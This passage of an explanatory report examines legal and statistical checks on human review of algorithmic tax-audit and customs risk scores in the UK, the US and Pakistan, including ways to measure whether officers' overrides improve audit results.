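- **Relevant considerations.** The officer relied on the score and ignored something that should have affected the decision, such as an explanation already on file.
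- **Fettered discretion.** The officer had a choice but followed the system without exercising it.
- **Duty of inquiry.** The officer did not find out enough about the facts before deciding.

A claim is easier to win if it does not depend on proving automation bias. If an officer penalises a plumber without reading the mileage log she sent, she can argue that the officer ignored the log, whatever the reason. Similarly, HMRC's failure to check its own payroll records before it suspended child benefit could support an argument that it did not make sufficient inquiries, without any evidence of what its staff thought of the travel data behind the suspensions.

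It is much harder to show that a whole office defers to its model. Officers rarely admit it, so the evidence would have to come from patterns, such as every high-risk case ending in an adverse decision. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the government might not collect such data, record it in enough detail, or publish it. A court would also have to rule out the possibility that officers followed the flags because the flags were correct.

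Judicial review is a demanding way to dispute a small bill. Nathwani notes that taxpayers cannot use the tax tribunals to enforce the standards in HMRC's published charter, and recommends specific legal duties for AI instead.

### US assessments and penalties

US courts presume that the tax the IRS has determined is correct, and the taxpayer has the burden of proving it wrong. The Supreme Court described this rule in *Welch v. Helvering* (1933). But a court can reject a "naked" assessment that has no factual foundation, and since 1998 the burden can move to the IRS if the taxpayer produces credible evidence, has kept proper records and has cooperated.

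The Tax Court also does not normally examine the IRS's motives or procedures in issuing a tax bill, a rule it set out in *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974). The plumber can argue that her vehicle costs were genuine, but she will rarely succeed by arguing that a classifier selected her return without reading it.

#### The case for dropping the presumption

In *Drop the Presumption of Correctness for Flawed IRS Algorithms*, Kovacev argues that both judges and IRS staff may defer to an algorithm, even when instructed not to rely on it. His example is the Reasonable Cause Assistant, software that IRS staff use when deciding whether a taxpayer's excuse is good enough to avoid a penalty. He would prefer the IRS to follow the transparency policy in a 2020 executive order on federal AI. Until it does, he proposes that courts deny the presumption of correctness to algorithmic determinations.

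The proposal would give the IRS a reason to document its systems, and taxpayers cannot easily disprove reasoning they have never seen. The main objection is that taxpayers hold most of the evidence about their own affairs. If a plumber's log is the only record of her mileage, making the IRS prove that she did not drive would reward people who keep no records.

Courts would also need to decide what counts as an algorithmic determination. The proposal makes most sense where software effectively settles the result, as it might when staff accept its answer on whether a taxpayer's excuse is valid. It makes less sense where a score only selected the return and an examiner then worked out the tax from bank records, because the bill depends on those records and can be right even if the score was wrong.

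#### Supervisor approval of penalties

Congress added a more direct human check in 1998. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the IRS cannot assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. One aim was to stop examiners from threatening penalties as a bargaining tool.

Courts have disagreed about how early the supervisor must approve a penalty. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York required approval by the time the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, the formal notice that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court moved the deadline up to the first formal communication of the penalty to the taxpayer. Two other appeals courts allowed later approval in 2022. *Kroner v. Commissioner* allows it at any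 time before assessment, and *Laidlaw's Harley Davidson Sales v. Commissioner* does too, as long as the supervisor still has the power to refuse.

In December 2024, the Treasury issued final regulations on when a supervisor must approve a penalty. If the taxpayer can contest the penalty in the Tax Court before assessment, the supervisor must generally approve it before the IRS sends the notice that allows the taxpayer to petition the court. Supervisors can approve most other penalties at any time before assessment. These later deadlines are easier to administer, but they weaken the protection against examiners using penalties to bargain, because an examiner may have discussed the penalty with the taxpayer for months before a supervisor sees it.

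The regulations under section 6751(b) require written approval, which can be electronic, but no signature or particular wording. The Tax Court has refused to require proof of how thoroughly a supervisor reviewed a penalty. A supervisor who approves 50 penalties in ten minutes may therefore satisfy the section, although the same conduct would look like token review under the GDPR.

No approval is needed for certain listed penalties, including those for filing or paying late, or for any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the automatic-calculation exception to a penalty for a substantial understatement of tax because a computer program had determined the penalty without an examiner. Under the 2024 regulations, the exception no longer applies if the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty or the underlying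 tax and an IRS employee considers the response.

The people who get no human check are therefore those who do not reply. They include people who never received the letter or did not understand it, as well as people with no defence. To protect them, an authority could have an officer look at a sample of unanswered penalty notices before assessment.

### Whether an oversight duty protects taxpayers

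The case for a legal duty of oversight is that it gives an identifiable person the power to reject a wrong flag and gives the taxpayer someone to question. It also makes checks harder to cut when staff are short. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County showed that people can correct many wrong scores if they have other information and the freedom to use it.

Nathwani doubts that putting an officer between the AI and the taxpayer is enough. An officer who reviews the output of an opaque model can only guess at how it reached the result, so the reasons the taxpayer receives are a reconstruction. Officers with many cases may become reluctant to overturn the model. If they instead re-examine every case thoroughly, the authority pays for the same work twice and loses the consistency that AI offers. A biased model can also affect every taxpayer, rather than only those a single biased officer deals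 with.

These objections are strongest when the model's output is effectively the decision, and weaker for audits, where the officer can justify the bill without explaining the score. The plumber's extra tax must follow from her receipts and mileage log, and she can dispute both. Officers also do not repeat all of the model's work, since it sorts millions of returns and they read only a small share of them. But the objection about opacity still applies to the selection, which the taxpayer may never be able to challenge.

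The concern that human oversight shields weak systems from scrutiny has a legal as well as a practical basis, because involving an officer can change which rules apply.

| Rule | Effect of an officer's involvement |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful review takes the decision outside the restriction |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful review removes the duty to provide safeguards for automated decisions |
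| EU AI Act | Review does not change a high-risk purpose |
| US section 6751(b) | An officer's consideration of a taxpayer's challenge ends the exception for automatic penalties |

Under the first two rules, an authority benefits most from a review that is just substantial enough to count as human. Neither rule limits how many innocent people a model may flag, so a duty of human oversight cannot replace a test of the model's accuracy. The duty protects taxpayers only if the authority has to prove that the review was real. The GDPR already goes some way towards requiring this proof, because organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with it.

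### The evidence file

No single document proves that human review was meaningful in every legal system. An authority should assemble its file before a dispute, because records written afterwards will look like attempts to justify the decision. A useful file covers five matters.

| Matter | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Written power to drop a flag, and cases where junior officers used it | A job title |
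| Information | A log of the records the officer opened besides the score | Permission to open them |
| Time | Hours available compared with the number of flags | A target time in the manual |
| Reasons | A fact from the taxpayer's file, recorded before the decision took effect | "High score" |
| Changed outcomes | Flags dropped or narrowed before any harm to the taxpayer | Payments restored after complaints |

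Authority matters in every system described here, but an officer may have it formally and not in practice. If an officer needs three approvals to drop a flag and none to pursue it, a court could reasonably doubt that the officer was free to choose. The file should therefore include the approval rules for both decisions.

The log of records addresses the GDPR guidelines' requirement to consider all the relevant data and the duty of inquiry in UK judicial review. It should also list relevant records that the officer could not open. In the plumber's case, a log showing that the officer read her mileage records and card receipts would be better evidence than a statement that officers always read the whole file.

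Comparing the hours needed for review with the hours available is often enough to establish whether reviewers had sufficient time. The same comparison showed that HMRC's rollout was rushed. If the office had only a quarter of the hours it needed, the other documents in the file are much weaker evidence.

An officer's reasons are the most important evidence in an individual case. They show a UK tribunal what the officer believed, and they show an EU regulator that the officer considered more than the score. The override record described earlier contains these reasons, so the authority only needs to keep that record retrievable. It can usually disclose the reasons without revealing the model's weights, which helps keep the risk rules secret.

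Changed outcomes show that officers do disagree with the model, but an office-wide total can hide an officer who never does. Suppose four officers each receive 300 similar flags. Three drop 60 each and the fourth drops none. The office can report a drop rate of 15%, yet a taxpayer whose case went to the fourth officer has a good argument that nobody really reviewed it. The file should break the figures down by officer and score band, and include a few complete cases in which the officer's reading of the evidence changed the result.

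## Measuring whether officer review improves results

Officers can meet every legal test for human involvement and still choose audits no better than the model would have alone. Authorities usually report an override rate and a hit rate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 returns. Officers drop 300, audit the other 700 and find errors in 350. The override rate is 30% and the hit rate is 50%, but neither figure shows whether review helped.

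Without the officers' review, the office would have audited all 1,000 returns. If none of the 300 dropped returns contained an error, the hit rate would have been 35%. If all of them did, it would have been 65%. The actual hit rate was 50%, so the review could have raised it by up to 15 percentage points or lowered it by up to 15.

### Auditing a sample of dropped returns

To find out, the authority can audit a random sample of the dropped returns, say 60 of the 300.

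| Errors found in the 60 | Estimated errors in all 300 | Hit rate of the model alone | Effect of review on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (20%) | 60 | 41% | Up 9 points |
| 30 (50%) | 150 | 50% | None |
| 42 (70%) | 210 | 56% | Down 6 points |

If the sample contains 12 errors, review raised the hit rate from 41% to 50% but missed about 60 incorrect returns. If it contains 30, the officers could have drawn the 300 returns by lottery with the same result. The general formula is:

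change in hit rate = share of flags dropped × (hit rate of kept returns − hit rate of dropped returns)

In the first row, that is 30% × (50% − 20%), or 9 points. The override rate supplies only the first factor.

With 60 audits, the 20% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The officers therefore missed between 30 and 90 incorrect returns, and review raised the hit rate by 6 to 12 points. A sample of 60 is large enough to distinguish 20% from 50%, but not 40% from 50%. That would take about 200 audits, which the office could collect over several years.

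A higher hit rate may not be worth the missed cases. By dropping 300 returns, the officers avoided 240 fruitless audits and missed 60 errors, or one error for every four fruitless audits. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, make this trade-off explicit by giving each kind of mistake a cost:

total cost = missed errors + *c* × fruitless audits

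Here *c* is the loss from a fruitless audit relative to the loss from a missed error. The total loss would have been 590*c* with the model alone and was 60 + 350*c* with review, so review is better if *c* is above one quarter.

A computer should draw the sample after the officers have made their decisions. The examiners should not know which returns a colleague dropped, because they might check those less carefully. The office should separately count returns that officers dropped for a legal reason, such as an expired deadline. The sample also burdens taxpayers, since 48 of the 60 audits in the first row would be of people whose returns were correct.

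### Comparing equal numbers of audits

The comparison so far allows 1,000 audits for the model's selections and 700 for the officers'. If the office has staff for only 700 either way, then without officer review it would have audited the 700 returns with the highest model scores. Splitting the same invented results by score shows how well those audits would have done.

| | Kept by officers | Dropped by officers (estimated) | All |
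|---|---|---|---|
| Top 700 scores | 290 errors in 520 returns | 45 errors in 180 returns | 335 in 700 (48%) |
| Bottom 300 scores | 60 errors in 180 returns | 15 errors in 120 returns | 75 in 300 (25%) |

The officers' 50% hit rate is only 2 points higher than the model could have achieved by leaving out its weakest flags. Even that difference is doubtful, because the estimate of 45 errors comes from 36 sampled returns and the true number could be between about 20 and 70.

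In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made a similar comparison for bail judges in a large US city. They compared the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while about 90% did worse, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

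The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a manager could not have told them apart by their override rates. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

An authority that assigns flags to officers at random could also adapt their method to judge review without auditing dropped returns. The two officers described earlier found 42 errors in 60 audits and 45 in 90. If that trend continued, auditing all 100 flags would find about 46 errors, which is the hit rate of the model alone. With only two officers, this estimate works only if they are equally skilled. Angelova and colleagues avoid that assumption by using many judges, but they still have to extend the trend beyond what they observed, so auditing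 a sample of dropped returns is more direct.

### Returns that officers add

Suppose the officers also audit 100 returns that the model did not flag, and 45 contain errors. The hit rate for these upward overrides is lower than the 50% for kept flags, but whether they were a mistake depends on how the office would otherwise have used those 100 audits.

Suppose officers pick 100 returns that the model did not flag, and audits find errors in 45 of them. If audits of 100 random unflagged returns find errors in only 8, the officers clearly knew something about the returns they picked. But a manager would audit random returns only to learn from them, so a tougher comparison is with the 100 returns that scored just below the model's cutoff. If audits find errors in 30 of those, the officers' picks contained 15 more. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the officers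 probably did better, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

### Money recovered per hour

Hit rates also don't measure the size of the errors. Suppose every audit takes 20 hours, screening takes 15 minutes per return, and the 700 audits recover $2.8 million. The 60 sampled audits of dropped returns recover $96,000, which suggests that auditing all 300 dropped returns would recover $480,000.

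| | Staff hours | Tax recovered | Recovered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 audits | 20,000 | $3.28 million | $164 |
| With review, 700 audits | 14,250 | $2.80 million | $196 |

Review frees 5,750 staff hours but gives up $480,000, or about $83 per hour freed. It pays only if staff can use those hours on work that brings in more than about $83 an hour.

These figures are much less stable than hit rates, because a few large cases can decide the result. If one of the 60 sampled audits had recovered an extra $300,000, the estimate for all the dropped returns would rise by $1.5 million. The model alone would then appear to recover $239 an hour, and review would look like a mistake. An authority can reduce this problem by sampling a larger share of those dropped returns that have a lot of tax at stake, then dividing each audit's result by that return's chance of selection.

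The authority should count tax that survives appeal and the cost of each audit, and ideally also the later tax payments that Lacoste and Farooq include in their targeting method for Pakistan.

### Testing whether officers know more than the model

Officers can have useful knowledge and still make worse decisions than the model, for example by giving that knowledge too much weight. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that can detect such knowledge even when the expert's decisions are worse than the model's. It pairs cases with nearly identical data, randomly swaps the expert's decisions within each pair, and repeats this many times. If the expert's real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert is probably using information that is not in the data.

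Suppose the office matches each of its 60 sampled dropped returns with a kept return that has nearly the same entries. In 30 of the pairs, exactly one return contains an error, and in 23 of those the error is in the kept return. If the officers knew nothing beyond the entries, the error would be in the kept return about half the time, and a count of 23 or more would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

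Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. An authority that gets this result should look for a better way to combine officers' judgment with the score, perhaps by adding the officers' information to the model. If the test finds no such information in a large sample, the case for letting officers override the score is weaker.

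### Showing the score to officers at random

By auditing returns that officers dropped, an authority can compare the model's results with and without officer review. To learn whether officers do better with the model than without it, the authority has to withhold the model's score from some officers or for some returns.

Suppose that next year officers see the score for a random 1,000 of 2,000 returns.

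| | Audits | Errors found | Fruitless audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Score hidden | 750 | 320 | 430 |

Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of incorrect returns. Officers who found 30 more errors therefore missed about 30 fewer, even though nobody knows how many errors there were in total. They also carried out 80 fewer fruitless audits. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result. With groups of this size, chance could explain the 30 extra errors, but probably not the 80 fewer fruitless audits.

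The calculation works only if the score affects the choice of audits and nothing else. The examiners who carry out the audits should not see the score, because they might search high-scoring returns more thoroughly. The 2,000 returns should also include some that the model did not flag. Otherwise, officers who cannot see the score still benefit from the model, because it has already selected the returns they review.

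Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often when the recommendation was visible, but did not make fewer mistakes. A rise in agreement is therefore not evidence of better review. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well if released without bail.

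The child-welfare trial by Grimon and Mills had a better result and measured it unusually well, because hospital records showed what happened to children whether or not staff had investigated their families. Among children whose families staff decided not to investigate, later harm was slightly lower when staff could see the score, though the evidence for this difference is only moderate. The score seems to have helped staff recognise which families they could safely leave alone.

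Grimon and Mills also estimated the results of using the algorithm alone, assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Staff who saw the score did at least as well, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Tax authorities rarely have an equivalent of hospital records, because nobody else routinely records signs of undetected evasion.

### Pakistan's customs trial

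Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue (FBR) set out to test both its risk software and its officers' use of it in one trial, which Best and colleagues planned for 25 January to 31 March 2026. The FBR wanted to know whether to buy a new program from an unnamed supplier. It loses more than 600 billion rupees a year to under-invoicing, according to the International Growth Centre's *Introducing anonymity and third-party information to combat customs tax evasion in Pakistan*.

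Such a trial can provide much better evidence than the usual announcement. In July 2025, the FBR said that a new AI system had shown "over 92% improved performance" in initial testing, according to Arab News' *Pakistan launches first-ever AI customs system to boost transparency, efficiency* (2025). That system may not be the one used in the trial.

The trial has two random parts.

| | Officers | Declarations |
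|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 96 | About 8,400 |
| Random change | 48 see the new software's screen and 48 do not | Full document check and physical examination, with the original channel hidden |
| Question | Does the extra information improve officers' assessments? | Which system is better at finding risky declarations? |

In the trial, a computer selects declarations at random within each channel and range of risk scores. The trial hides the original channel from officers because an officer who knew that the old system had cleared a shipment might expect to find nothing. The selection does not depend on which officer receives the declaration, so each part of the trial can use data from the other.

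#### Judging the accuracy of the two systems

The trial classes a case as high-risk only if the officer assesses extra tax of more than 2% of the declared tax and more than 100,000 rupees. The 100,000-rupee limit is the higher of the two when the declared tax is below 5 million rupees. An importer who declares 1 million rupees of tax and owes 1.09 million is therefore low-risk, even though the extra tax is 9% of the declared amount.

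Best and colleagues plan to compare how many high-risk declarations each system catches and how many of its flags are right. They will also calculate the area under the curve, which is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen high-risk declaration higher than a randomly chosen low-risk one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The main head-to-head comparison is McNemar's test, which looks only at declarations where one system was right and the other wrong. Suppose the new system alone is right on 230 and the old one alone on 170. The test statistic is:

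(230 − 170)² ÷ (230 + 170) = 9

If the systems were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur about 3 times in 1,000. A second test, by Alpaydin, compares how the systems perform on data they have not seen. The researchers will also measure how far each system's predictions are from the tax recovered, and whether combining the predictions works better than using either alone.

Overall accuracy can mislead when few declarations are high-risk. If only 5% are, a system that flags nothing is right 95% of the time, so detection rates should be reported alongside McNemar's test. The comparison may also favour the new software, which predicts whether a declaration will meet the tax rule. The old system is counted as predicting high risk whenever it chose yellow or red. If it chose yellow because of a doubtful country of origin, it could be right about the origin and still be counted as wrong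 about the tax. The plan allows for separate definitions of risk for origin and tariff codes, which would help.

The researchers will also estimate how much waiting the new software could prevent. If it could safely move 100 of every 1,000 declarations from yellow to green, and yellow ones take 20 hours longer to clear, traders would save 2,000 hours.

#### Why only the control officers' cases count

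The accuracy tests use only declarations handled by the 48 officers without the new screen. An officer who sees the software's predicted price may look harder at the declared price, or simply adopt the prediction. The officer's assessment would then agree with the software partly because the software had influenced it. Agreement from officers who have never seen the predictions is much better evidence that the software is right.

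This protection leaves about 4,200 of the 8,400 declarations for measuring accuracy. It also works only if the two groups of officers don't discuss cases. According to the plan, several officers may handle the same declaration, so some control cases may not be fully independent of the software.

#### Measuring the effect of the information

To measure whether the screen helps officers, the researchers compare how the two groups' results change after the treated officers receive it. In simplified form, their regression is:

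result = *β* × (officer has the screen × date is after launch) + officer effect + week effect + traits of the declaration + error

The result can be the amount of tax recovered, whether any was recovered, or whether the officer found a high-risk case. The officer effect removes lasting differences between officers, such as skill, and the week effect removes changes that affect all officers. The coefficient *β* is the effect of the screen. Suppose treated officers recover tax on 10% of declarations before the launch and 14% after, while control officers go from 11% to 12%. The estimate of *β* is then 4 − 1, or 3 percentage points.

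Some treated officers may ignore the screen. If treated officers open it for only 60% of their declarations, a 3-point effect across all their declarations implies an effect of about 5 points on those where they used it. The FBR could expect about 3 points from buying the software, and might get closer to 5 if officers used it more.

The trial may be too small to detect a modest effect, because the researchers randomised 96 officers rather than 8,400 separate declarations, and one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is only 0.05, the 8,400 declarations contain about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. With tax recovered on a fifth of declarations, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, though data from before the launch could narrow it.

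In an earlier randomised trial by Chalendard and Duhaut, giving customs inspectors detailed comments on some declarations raised reports of fraud by 3.1 points. The Pakistani trial could miss an effect of that size. In the earlier trial, better information had much less effect on revenue where potential tax losses and opportunities for corruption were large. An average effect could therefore hide a failure on the shipments that matter most, so the FBR should ask for results broken down by the amount of tax at stake.

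#### Fraud that officers do not find

Even a full inspection reveals only what the officer finds and reports. If officers routinely miss a type of fraud, or take bribes to overlook undervaluation, the affected declarations will be recorded as low-risk in the trial, and software that correctly flags them will score worse.

Profit's *Faceless Customs system leads to Rs100 billion revenue loss in three months* reports that Pakistani customs' internal auditors reviewed 13,140 declarations from the winter of 2024–25 and found discrepancies in 2,530, or 19%. About 76% of these declarations had gone through the red channel. Unless most of the discrepancies were in the other 24%, the auditors found many errors that red-channel checks had missed. The report does not describe the sample as random, so 19% is not an estimate of the error rate for all imports.

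Officers can also assess too much tax. The trial counts the tax they assess before any dispute with the importer, and its main measure counts any reduction in tax as zero. An officer who set prices too high half the time and too low the other half would therefore appear to recover tax. The researchers say they may also include reductions, which would correct this bias.

A second team could re-examine a few hundred of the declarations without knowing the first result or either system's prediction. If the team found fraud in 10 of 200 declarations that the first officers had passed, the FBR could estimate that about 5% of its "low-risk" labels were wrong. Physical re-examination would have to happen before the goods left the port, so the FBR would need to plan it in advance.

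The trial seems to have no published results. Its public registration still lists it as ongoing, and the IGC's project page lists no findings. The design is a good model for other authorities, but the trial does not yet provide evidence for or against the software or the officers.

### A table for routine monitoring

A trial's results can go out of date as staff, models and taxpayers change, so an authority can keep checking with a small set of figures each quarter. The values below continue the example of the 1,000 flagged returns.

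| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward overrides, by officer and reason | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | Officers or reasons that stand out | Whether the dropped returns were correct |
| Upward overrides, by officer and reason | 100 returns added | Schemes the model may be missing | Whether other audits would have found more |
| Hit rate by type of decision | Kept 50%, dropped 20%, added 45% | Whether officers can tell good flags from bad | Errors that examiners overlook |
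| Time per case | 15 minutes to screen, 20 hours to audit | Whether officers had time to read the file | How carefully they read it |
| Reversals on appeal | 28 of 350 findings (8%) | Findings that did not stand up | Wrong bills that nobody disputed |
| Missed cases in a random sample of unflagged returns | 8 of 100 (8%) | Errors that both the model and the officers pass over | Rare types of fraud |

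The third row is the most useful and the only one that requires audits of dropped returns. Breaking it down by the officers' reasons for dropping returns can show where review goes wrong. Suppose officers dropped 40 of the 60 sampled returns as "explained by evidence on file", and 4 of those contain errors. They dropped the other 20 as "too small to justify an audit", and 8 of those contain errors. The first reason looks sound. Officers expected small errors in the second group, so its 40% error rate is not necessarily a problem, but the authority should check whether the amounts were small.

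The same breakdown is much less reliable for individual officers. If 20 officers share the 300 dropped returns equally, each has dropped 15, and the sample contains about 3 of those 15, too few to judge an officer. The office can pool several years, give more dropped returns a second reading, or use test cases with known answers to look for individual problems. Comparisons between officers are fair only if the officers receive similar flags, which random assignment ensures.

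Appeal results should be broken down in the same way. If appeals overturn 8% of findings overall but 25% of those on returns that officers added, the 45% hit rate for added returns overstates their value. Appeal results arrive late, so the table should group them by the year of the original decision. Otherwise, a fall in reversals this quarter could reflect better audits two years ago or a backlog at the tribunal.

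None of these measures shows whether the authority achieved more with the audits than it would have without them. In India, inspections based on an accurate model made little difference, but this became clear only by comparison with a group of flagged firms that had been withheld. An authority could run a similar test by leaving a small random group of flagged returns to its ordinary procedures and comparing the tax recovered from this group and the rest after two years.

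Managers should avoid making any single row a target, because officers can raise their hit rate by dropping every difficult return or lower their override rate by accepting every flag. It is safer to decide in advance what combination of results would lead to a change. For example, if dropped returns contain errors almost as often as kept ones for two years running, the office could stop officers from dropping flags for the least reliable reasons and audit those returns in order of score.
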